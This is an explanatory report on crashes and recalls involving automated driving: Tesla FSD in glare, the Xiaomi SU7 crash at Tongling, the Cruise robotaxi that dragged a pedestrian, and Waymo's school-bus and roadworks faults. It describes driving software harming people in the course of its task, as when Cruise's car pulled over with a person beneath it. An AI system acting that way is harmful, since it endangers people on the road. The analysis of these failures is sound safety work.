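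Musk also argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. This supports the idea that a camera-based car could eventually drive wherever a person can, but it is less reassuring about glare, which had already caused human drivers to crash on the same stretch of road. According to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles add radar and laser sensors to their cameras.

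### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, numbered PE24031, on 17 October 2024. By then, Tesla had reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Michael Brooks, head of the non-profit Center for Auto Safety, told ABC News that the agency had placed responsibility on the driver in its earlier Autopilot investigation, but was now examining whether the car could detect hazards.

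In its November 2024 letter, NHTSA wrote that drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. Tesla had assigned drivers that responsibility when it argued with the NTSB after the Mountain View crash. The responsibility is hard to meet in glare, because a bend in the road can take a car out of suitable conditions within seconds.

On 18 March 2026 the agency closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The table compares the two opening summaries.

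| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
| Cars covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Model years | 2016 to 2024 | 2016 to 2026 |
| Crashes counted | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged failure | Not reacting appropriately to reduced visibility | Not detecting that visibility has degraded the system, and not warning the driver appropriately |

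The number of cars covers those equipped with FSD, whether or not they have ever failed in poor visibility. The investigation now includes two more model years. The injury count is uncertain. NHTSA lists two "injury incidents" but only one injury, perhaps because it counts the fatal crash as an injury incident. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which relies on Reuters, reports two injury crashes in addition to the fatal one.

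An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but an open investigation is not a finding of defect. NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation on the reasoning that the systems had performed as designed. That reasoning would be harder to apply here, because Tesla built a system to detect degraded vision.

*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, states that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's files contained more crashes in similar conditions with late or missing alerts, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

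The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. When it opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA also listed six recent incidents that might be related but had not yet been analysed.

### Tesla's update after the fatal crash

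Tesla submitted its report on the Rimrock crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash. The next day, it began developing an update to the degradation detection system. NHTSA does not say that one led to the other, though the timing suggests a connection.

According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. "Affected" could mean an earlier warning, a slower impact or an avoided crash. It is not publicly known whether Rimrock was one of the three. The agency is concerned about both the original system and the updated one, and in March 2026 it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

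Tesla also made the warning less conspicuous in 2024, changing the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the chime. A quieter alert might annoy drivers less if false alarms were common, but a driver who is looking away can miss it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the changes affect drivers.

### The letter of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. The answers to several could show where the system fails. The agency asked how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage. It also asked for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for a list of conditions the system cannot recognise. Another request was for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which could help calculate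 a crash rate.

The letter includes questions about how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla had in the datasets for both versions of the vision failsafe, and when it expanded those datasets. Tesla's answers would provide the direct evidence about training data that the earlier crash investigations almost entirely lack.

Another request concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had already given to NHTSA. The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. Its contents are not public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* cautions that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, so it does not prove that Tesla privately regretted removing radar.

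NHTSA also asked whether 15 public statements about FSD were accurate, including Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla said that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". That is about 200 million miles a day, but it does not show that FSD will react safely. A large fleet will record many blinding sunsets, but Tesla still has to find those recordings, label them correctly and make the car respond safely.

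### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. The company settled a lawsuit brought by Story's daughter on undisclosed terms.

In April 2025 Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said keeps glare from degrading the cameras' performance. The phrase apparently refers to giving the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, which can preserve detail in very bright and very dark areas. This method cannot recover detail from pixels that have already reached their maximum, or from light that dust has scattered.

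A year later, Tesla executives said they had changed the cameras and added stricter visibility checks. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, as saying FSD becomes unavailable if residue or something similar prevents a camera from capturing a clear image. Residue on the glass can make glare worse, but a clean camera pointed at the sun can also fail.

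Glare can also weaken the driver supervision that Tesla's position depends on. Since 2024, FSD has monitored drivers mainly with a camera that tracks their face and eyes. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the owner's manual says this monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the eyes, and people tend to wear sunglasses when the sun is low. Tesla says version 15, which it began releasing in November 2026, works better with sunglasses. According to the release notes, published in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), version 15 also monitors drivers less strictly in the faster driving profiles.

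In October 2026 the federal investigation was still at the engineering analysis stage, and NHTSA had not announced a defect finding or a recall over degraded visibility.

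## Tongling, 2025: a Xiaomi SU7 at a motorway roadworks barrier

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete post at roadworks on a motorway near Tongling, in Anhui province, China. The car caught fire, and the three students inside died. They were travelling from Wuhan to sit an exam for public-sector jobs the next day.

The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), Xiaomi's driver assistance for motorways, which steers, controls speed, changes lanes and takes ramps along a planned route. NOA is a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road. The roadworks had closed part of the motorway and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car hit the post at the opening of this diversion.

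### Xiaomi's timeline

Xiaomi published data from the car on 1 April. In the table, the earlier warnings come from the website Pandayoo, the driver's inputs from Carscoops, and the time of impact from *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), a Chinese news feature reposted on Wenxuecity.

| Time | Speed (km/h) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22:28:17 | – | Warning for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | – | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
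| 22:44:24 | 116 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; NOA begins to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | – | Driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31 percent of the way |
| 22:44:26 | – | Wheel is 1 degree to the right, brake pedal at 38 percent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | 97 | Car hits the concrete post |

China drives on the right, so the opposite carriageway was on the car's left. The driver may have been trying to steer into the diversion when she hit the post beside it.

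The two early warnings came about 16 and 8 minutes before the crash, so they are weak evidence of where the driver was looking at 22:44. She took over about a second after the obstacle warning, which suggests she was not deeply distracted by then.

All of this is Xiaomi's account. The company gave its data to the police on 31 March but had not been able to examine the wreck when it published the timeline. Jiemian, a Chinese news outlet, reported that the Tongling authorities had set up a special investigation team. The authorities do not appear to have published a report as of October 2026. The public usually cannot see crash reports in China, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*.

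Some findings do become public. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes an official report on an October 2025 crash in Jiangxi province. A Changan car using driver assistance failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer, and three members of a family died. The investigators named the driver's overreliance and distraction as the primary causes. Without a similar report on Tongling, nobody outside the investigation can check Xiaomi's timeline or say whether the impact or the fire killed the three students. Relatives asked why the doors would not open, and Xiaomi replied that it could not yet tell whether the doors could have been opened.

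### A closed lane on an open map

Roadworks can make several of a car's sources of information wrong at once. The map shows a closed lane as open until someone updates it. The permanent lane markings may still lead straight to the barrier. A diversion may require the car to cross the central reservation and drive on a carriageway that the map marks for oncoming traffic.

Roadworks sites also use different markers, such as cones, water-filled plastic barriers, concrete blocks or a worker with a flag. A car has to recognise how the objects are arranged as well as what they are, because a row of cones slanting across a lane closes it, while the same row along the edge leaves it open. Waymo's driverless cars, which have far more sensors than the SU7, have also entered closed lanes.

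The Chinese industry ministry's draft safety standard for driver assistance, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (工业和信息化部, 2025), forbids the system to change into an oncoming lane or to start a lane change across a solid line. It makes an exception for roadworks. A car may cross a solid line, and even enter an oncoming lane, to get around them, but it is meant to end the manoeuvre back in its original lane. Neither rule clearly covers a long diversion on the opposite carriageway.

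### Objects that the emergency braking ignored

The SU7's NOA function issued an obstacle warning and began to slow the car, but automatic emergency braking (AEB), which can brake much harder, did not activate.

TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) reports that Xiaomi's automatic emergency braking (AEB) could respond to a stationary vehicle at night at up to 120 km/h. The SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h, so a parked car in the same place would have been within the stated range. But the AEB did not respond to traffic cones, barriers or guardrails. Xiaomi's own examples of obstacles it did not respond to were cones, water-filled barriers, stones and animals, according to the Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后* (2025). The list does not include concrete posts, though it was not meant to be complete.

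TechNode links the exclusion to concern about false alarms, which also shaped the braking rules of Uber, Tesla and Ford. False alarms are a considerable risk at roadworks, where a car may pass hundreds of cones at close range. Wenxuecity's feature describes Kang Lin, a professional driver-assistance tester, who expected a car to misjudge a road sign and kept his foot ready on the accelerator. When the car braked sharply, he overrode it at once and avoided a possible rear-end collision, but few owners know a system well enough to do that.

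The SU7's software detected an obstacle in its path and issued a warning, but it had no rule that allowed hard braking for an object of that type. Better training data might still have helped NOA to detect the barrier sooner. The published data does not show why the warning came so late. Darkness, limited sensor range and poor recognition of roadworks could each have contributed, as could the filtering of stationary objects described for the Ford crashes.

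The students' car was the standard version of the SU7, which has no lidar. Lidar might have produced an earlier warning in the dark, but it would not by itself have made the AEB brake for a type of object that Xiaomi had excluded.

In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s for a software update because their motorway assistance could respond inadequately in extreme situations. OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs Due to AI Driving Assist Safety* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes a fatal crash to the system's failure, but this is the database's classification, not an investigator's finding. In November Xiaomi announced that its AEB had become better at recognising static obstacles such as walls and poles, according to 42how's *Is Xiaomi's Enhanced Safety Driving System a Game Changer?*. If that improvement extends to cars without lidar at motorway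 speeds, it addresses the gap that mattered at Tongling.

### Two seconds or four

According to Xiaomi's timeline, the impact came between two and four seconds after the warning. If the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, it covered about 59 metres in two seconds, 89 metres in three or 118 metres in four.

The newspaper article *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025) reports that the car was about 64 metres from the obstacle when the warning came. A car at 116 km/h travels that far in two seconds, so the figure may be a journalist's calculation rather than a measurement.

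The next table assumes that the 64-metre figure is correct and uses the earlier stopping formula for a dry road. It also assumes full braking once the response begins and, for simplicity, no braking before then.

| Response time | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (the car brakes fully at once) | 0 metres | Impact at about 38 km/h |
| 1 second | 32 metres | Impact at about 87 km/h |
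| 2.3 seconds | 74 metres | Impact at 116 km/h, before braking begins |
| 10 seconds | 322 metres | Impact at 116 km/h, before braking begins |

The last two response times come from TechNode. It cites NHTSA for an average response of 2.3 seconds to an urgent alert, and Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 for at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver's return to control. Those guidelines were probably the recommended standard for Level 3 and higher systems that China issued that month. A driver using a Level 2 system is already supposed to be watching the road, so Xiaomi did not necessarily break a rule by giving less time. But to stop before the barrier, a driver with the average response time would have needed the warning about 146 metres away, more than twice the reported distance.

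The driver responded faster than average but did not brake fully. Zhu Xichan, a professor of vehicle safety at Tongji University, said in the same newspaper article that the driver had too little time, and that her response may not have been entirely correct because she pressed the brake only about 30 percent of the way. By the estimate in the table, full braking after one second would have cut the impact speed by only about another 10 km/h. The car could have cut it much more, but only if its software had braked fully as soon as it reported the obstacle.

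If the interval was four seconds, however, the car was 118 metres away and could have stopped in time, because stopping takes about 104 metres with a one-second response. Xiaomi's published timeline is uncertain by two seconds, so it does not show whether the driver could still have prevented the crash. The car's original data may be precise enough to settle the question.

Zhu also argued that a car should disable NOA for a driver who remains distracted after two or more warnings. The rule is sensible, but the published data does not show that it would have applied here. The two early warnings were for different things and came more than eight minutes apart, and the timeline shows no repeat of either.

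### What Chinese regulators changed

China's vehicle standards committee had been working on a mandatory standard for assisted driving since January 2024, well before the crash, according to its drafting note, 全国汽车标准化技术委员会's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025). Carmakers' representatives met to write the first complete draft in late April 2025, about three weeks after the crash. The deaths may have made the rules stricter or sped them up, but OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) is only partly right to present stricter rules as a result of the crash.

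Regulators approved the standard, GB 47955—2026, on 27 June 2026, according to the Beijing News report *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists requirements for the system's functions, data recording, driver interaction, user instructions and training.

The September 2025 draft, which may differ from the final version, includes a track test in which a car with its assistance switched on meets a simulated roadworks site. The car passes if it avoids hitting anything by changing lanes or braking, including emergency braking. This gives manufacturers a reason to add roadworks barriers to the objects their AEB responds to. Most of the track tests use the highest speed a driver can set, which for a motorway system may be 120 km/h.

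Manufacturers would also have to state how their systems deal with roadworks and which limits of the operational design domain the car cannot detect. For each undetectable limit, they would have to explain why failing to detect it would not make the system unsafe. An outside expert could have asked Uber a similar question before the Tempe crash.

One track test is weak evidence about a hazard that varies from site to site. The draft requires only a single run of each test, and a manufacturer could prepare its software for the test layout. It also requires 72 hours of driving on public roads for each of two broad road categories, which a car could complete without meeting a diversion like the one at Tongling.

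The draft rules on attention are stricter than those in the earlier American cases. The car must warn a driver within five seconds of the driver looking away. If the driver does not look back, the car must escalate the warning within three more seconds, tell the driver to take control within another five, and begin stopping within another ten. After repeated lapses, it must disable assistance for a time, much as Zhu proposed. But the full sequence can last 23 seconds, during which a car at 116 km/h covers about 740 metres, so it would not help a driver who has two seconds to respond to a barrier.

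The standards affect advertising less directly. City News Service reports that terms such as "L2.9" and "hands-free operation" will lose their marketing value because the standards define what each level of system must do. It also quotes Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, as saying that any software update affecting automated control must first pass safety validation, including road tests. Carmakers had been selling cars with powerful hardware and adding functions month by month. Validation should catch some faults before they reach customers, but it could delay a repair like the one Xiaomi made in its recall.

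The driver assistance standard was not yet in force in October 2026. By August of that year, about 61 million passenger cars in China had Level 2 assistance, and about 15 million of those had navigation-assisted systems like Xiaomi's NOA, according to IT之家's *中国信通院：截至 8 月，国内约 1500 万辆乘用车具备领航驾驶辅助（NOA）功能* (2026). The industry ministry presents the standard mainly as a condition for approving new products, so cars already on the road may depend on recalls and voluntary updates for improvements.

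A separate mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that these systems must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person, and lists Xiaomi among the companies that helped draft the standard. The ministry gave two carmakers conditional approval for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and was working on a second group in October 2026, according to Zaobao's *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026). Level 3 drivers don't have to watch the road, so they will need a much earlier warning of a closed lane than the driver got at Tongling.

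## San Francisco, 2023: a Cruise robotaxi that chose the wrong response after a collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at the junction of 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) along the road. Carrier Management (2024) reported that she survived with serious injuries.

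The robotaxi was a modified Chevrolet Bolt carrying no passengers or safety driver, so no one on board could stop it from pulling over. Most of the cars in the earlier cases did little or nothing about what was in front of them, but this one responded to the collision. The record shows how its software chose a harmful action from its list of permitted responses.

Most of the evidence comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's review with the California Public Utilities Commission, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's text, and Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, advises readers to assume that both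 documents show Cruise in the best possible light. If so, the findings that count against the company are more credible than those that excuse it.

### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The table follows Exponent's timeline, except for the first two speeds, which come from Koopman. Times are relative to the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
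| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her; software records a side impact |
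| 0.23 | – | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | Robotaxi sets off to pull over |
| 3.8 | – | Traction control responds to a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 | – | Software detects a fault and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | 0 | Robotaxi stops for good |

The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for half a minute. It accelerated while she crossed its lane because it predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that accelerating was inconsistent with a California rule on reducing speed near a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The rule also allows a driver to take other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety, so it is debatable whether the robotaxi broke it.

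About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, the software's forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's path. It had no rule for a crash in the next lane that might throw someone in front of the robotaxi, and the robotaxi did not slow down when the crash happened.

Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's own calculation that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her would have prevented any contact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point. Exponent is more convincing when it says that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people take longer to react.

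### How the software chose between stopping and pulling over

After a collision, the software could keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the collision seemed.

According to Exponent, the software registered a collision once sensor readings passed a threshold. It classified the other object either as a motor vehicle or other large object, or as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. The second group included anything the software could not identify and everything else that did not fit the first. The software then classified the impact as front, rear, left or right and estimated the likelihood of injury. In a collision like this one, it required an emergency stop after a frontal impact. It rated a side impact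 as less severe and let the car move to the outermost lane before stopping.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible. If another vehicle scrapes the side of a robotaxi and nobody is hurt, staying in a traffic lane blocks the street and risks a second crash. Smart Cities Dive also reports complaints about stranded Cruise cars almost from the start of the service, and accusations that the cars had interfered with emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design.

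Treating front and side impacts differently also makes some sense, because a person struck by the front of a car can end up under it, while someone struck by its side is more likely to fall beside it. The danger was that the car's response depended so heavily on the software's judgement of where the impact had been.

The software determined the point of impact from the object's lidar-tracked position just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar's view of her was largely blocked. Only one raised leg was visible, bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact although the front bumper had hit her.

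Even after misjudging the collision, the robotaxi would probably have stayed where it was if its map had been correct. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the edge of that lane was labelled wrongly on the map, so the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

### Why the robotaxi stopped again

The robotaxi reached 7.7 mph while dragging the pedestrian. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to pull over, so the robotaxi could have dragged her five times as far as it did.

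The car stopped sooner because her body was interfering with the wheels. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a sign of a malfunction. Luu, who writes about software engineering, says in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report that the software flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. The car then followed its rule for that kind of fault and stopped.

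Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to stop. Even from its top speed of 7.7 mph, that is an average deceleration of only about 0.12 *g*, compared with 0.44 *g* when it braked after hitting her. Koopman concludes that the fault had triggered a gentler procedure, in which the car slows gradually. The software was responding to a supposed equipment fault, which did not call for hard braking.

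### No check for a person under the car

Exponent describes four impact locations, and none of them is underneath the car. Its published text also doesn't mention any check that the space under the car was clear before it moved. A blacked-out passage might describe such a check, but if there was one, it did not work in this crash.

A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The anti-lock brakes had activated when the front wheel ran over her, and traction control came on as her body resisted the car's movement. The software does not appear to have combined these signals with the fact that a pedestrian had just disappeared in front of the bumper. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated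 before driving on.

Cruise also had remote contractors in Arizona who could see and hear what was happening around the car. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One later recalled seeing and hearing the bumps.

In notes for a meeting with NHTSA the next day, Cruise employees linked the pull-over to the remote staff's description of the crash as a minor collision. That description can't have made the car move, because the car set off 0.05 seconds after stopping, before anyone had connected. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff's approval. A short wait would have barely delayed other traffic, and the staff could have asked for help or looked at the side camera.

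### Was it only a tracking error?

This was arguably a failure of perception, and the list of responses was adequate. Exponent identifies the mistaken side impact as the root cause of the movement. If the car had located the impact correctly, it would have chosen an emergency stop, which was on the list. The unstable classification of the pedestrian did not affect the choice, because the software treated unidentified objects as vulnerable road users. That was a safer rule than Uber's in Tempe, where the car ignored an unidentified object unless it was directly in its path. The crash therefore does not fit the missing-response gap, in which a system recognises a hazard but has no suitable action available.

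But the emergency stop would have been the right choice here only because a frontal impact happened to indicate that a person might be under the car. If a cyclist fell against the side of a robotaxi and slid under it, software with better tracking could locate the impact correctly and still pull over with the cyclist underneath, unless it rated the collision as severe for some other reason.

The design lacked a condition on when to use an existing response. Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath it. Under that rule, losing track of the pedestrian would itself have been a reason to stay still. Cruise's software instead acted on the pedestrian's last known position.

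More training data might have helped the car to recognise legs in the side camera or to track a person lying close to the bumper, but it could not have extended the lidar's field of view. A shortage of examples also did not cause the map error or the decision to move without waiting for the remote staff. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed, so the car was probably following the rules Cruise had written.

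### The recall

On 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect pedestrians under a car or beyond its immediate surroundings. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event.

Later that month, Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such collisions would be rare for any one car but more frequent across a fleet. If each of the 950 systems that Cruise later recalled had driven 100 miles a day, they would have covered about 35 million miles a year. At Cruise's estimated rate, such a collision would happen between once every three and a half months and once every three years.

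Cruise recalled all 950 systems on 2 November 2023 and updated the software that detects collisions. It said the updated software would have kept the car still after the collision on 2 October. Like Uber when it reran the Tempe crash, Cruise tested its own fix on an event it had already studied closely. In the recall filing, Cruise did not say whether it had added a check for people under the car or only improved how the software located impacts. It also proposed no change there to how the cars drove near pedestrians before a collision.

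### Disclosure, penalties and the end of Cruise

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At meetings with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles, employees played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. A poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent to NHTSA one and nine days after the crash, according to Luu. Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and its owner General Motors, said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, but it had not interviewed them.

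The California department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless fleet everywhere. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the state utilities commission's case and $1.5 million to NHTSA over the incomplete reports. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

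General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. The following month, NHTSA closed its investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three with injuries and none fatal. It cites the recall and the fact that Cruise's software was no longer running on public roads as reasons for closing the case, and makes no finding on whether the cars had driven cautiously enough before the collisions.

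## Waymo, 2024 to 2026: rare situations in a large driverless fleet

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. In November 2026 it recalled 4,488 vehicles, compared with the 950 systems Cruise recalled three years earlier. Waymo's cars have no safety driver, and customers don't have to watch the road, so the software must handle unfamiliar situations itself or get help from remote staff.

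The fleet also drives so far that it repeatedly meets situations few people ever encounter. When NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved near school buses in October 2025, the cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about 2 million a week. The agency had learned of one incident and inferred from the mileage that there had probably been others. If a situation arises once in 10 million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 800 years, while the fleet would meet it about every five weeks.

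Waymo's cars also run much the same software, so if one car misreads a closed lane, the next will probably misread it too. Human drivers make mistakes at the same spot, but they differ in skill and attention, and most get past the closure.

### Towed vehicles, poles and chains

Waymo owns its cars and corrects most faults by updating their software. Federal law still requires it to file a recall with NHTSA for a safety defect, even if it has already repaired the defect, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. Waymo writes these filings, so they reflect its own view of each fault, but several describe the software's mistake in useful detail.

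In February 2024 Waymo recalled 444 vehicles after two minor collisions in Arizona. The software could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025). Pickup trucks are familiar, but a towed one may face backwards or hang at an angle. It goes wherever the tow truck pulls it, whereas prediction software usually projects that a vehicle will travel roughly the way it points. More recordings of towed vehicles might correct this, and so might giving more weight to the vehicle's measured movement. Uber's software also gave measured movement too little weight in Tempe.

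Later that year Waymo recalled more than 670 cars because one of them had hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix in May. Wooden poles are common on American streets, so Waymo's data is unlikely to have contained too few of them. The company's next recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles, after its cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between 2022 and 2024 without injuring anyone. A chain across a driveway fills few pixels and reflects few laser pulses, so a detector can miss it even if the training set includes chains.

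NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 after reports of 22 incidents. Several involved what the agency called "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", according to KTVU. Waymo replied that it had already identified the weakness and was working on updates. It released the new software that November, and all the affected cars had it by late December.

### Stopped school buses

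American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars recognised the buses and generally slowed or stopped, but some then set off again too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing on the fault, gives the cause. Waymo had designed the software not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While waiting for a school bus, the software could conclude that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. This rule had been in place for some time without causing trouble. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, which made it much more likely to conclude that the car was blocking a bus.

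This resembles the Cruise crash in San Francisco, where a sensible rule about clearing the road also produced a dangerous movement. The school bus fault also makes it harder to rely on a long safety record. A car that had behaved well around school buses for years could stop doing so after an update to a different part of its software, so the miles it drove before the update were weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

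Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and drove on before the stop arm retracted. Engineers found the cause in October, and the corrected software reached every affected car by 17 November. The fleet was driving 2 million miles a week, so it covered about 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

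The correction was meant to stop the software from ranking clearing the way above staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, but the incidents continued. The NTSB is investigating cases in Austin, Texas, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026, and has not yet determined a probable cause. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026.

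The later cases may have a different cause. The recall addressed one way the software could cause a stopped car to move, but a car could also pass a bus because the software failed to detect the stop arm or classified the bus as parked. Until the NTSB or NHTSA publishes its findings, it is impossible to tell whether the repair failed or fixed only part of the problem.

Waymo's cars also responded weakly to flooding they could detect. The company acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane it might be unable to cross could slow down without stopping.

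### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo extended its service to freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025. Roadworks on these freeways are as hard for a car to interpret as the ones at Tongling.

The table's April and May entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The November entries come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

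| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | One incident of a car driving past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 19 April | Phoenix | Five more incidents of the same kind |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drive between the cones closing the next lane and enter lanes with active construction |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame, California | Three cars enter an active closure |
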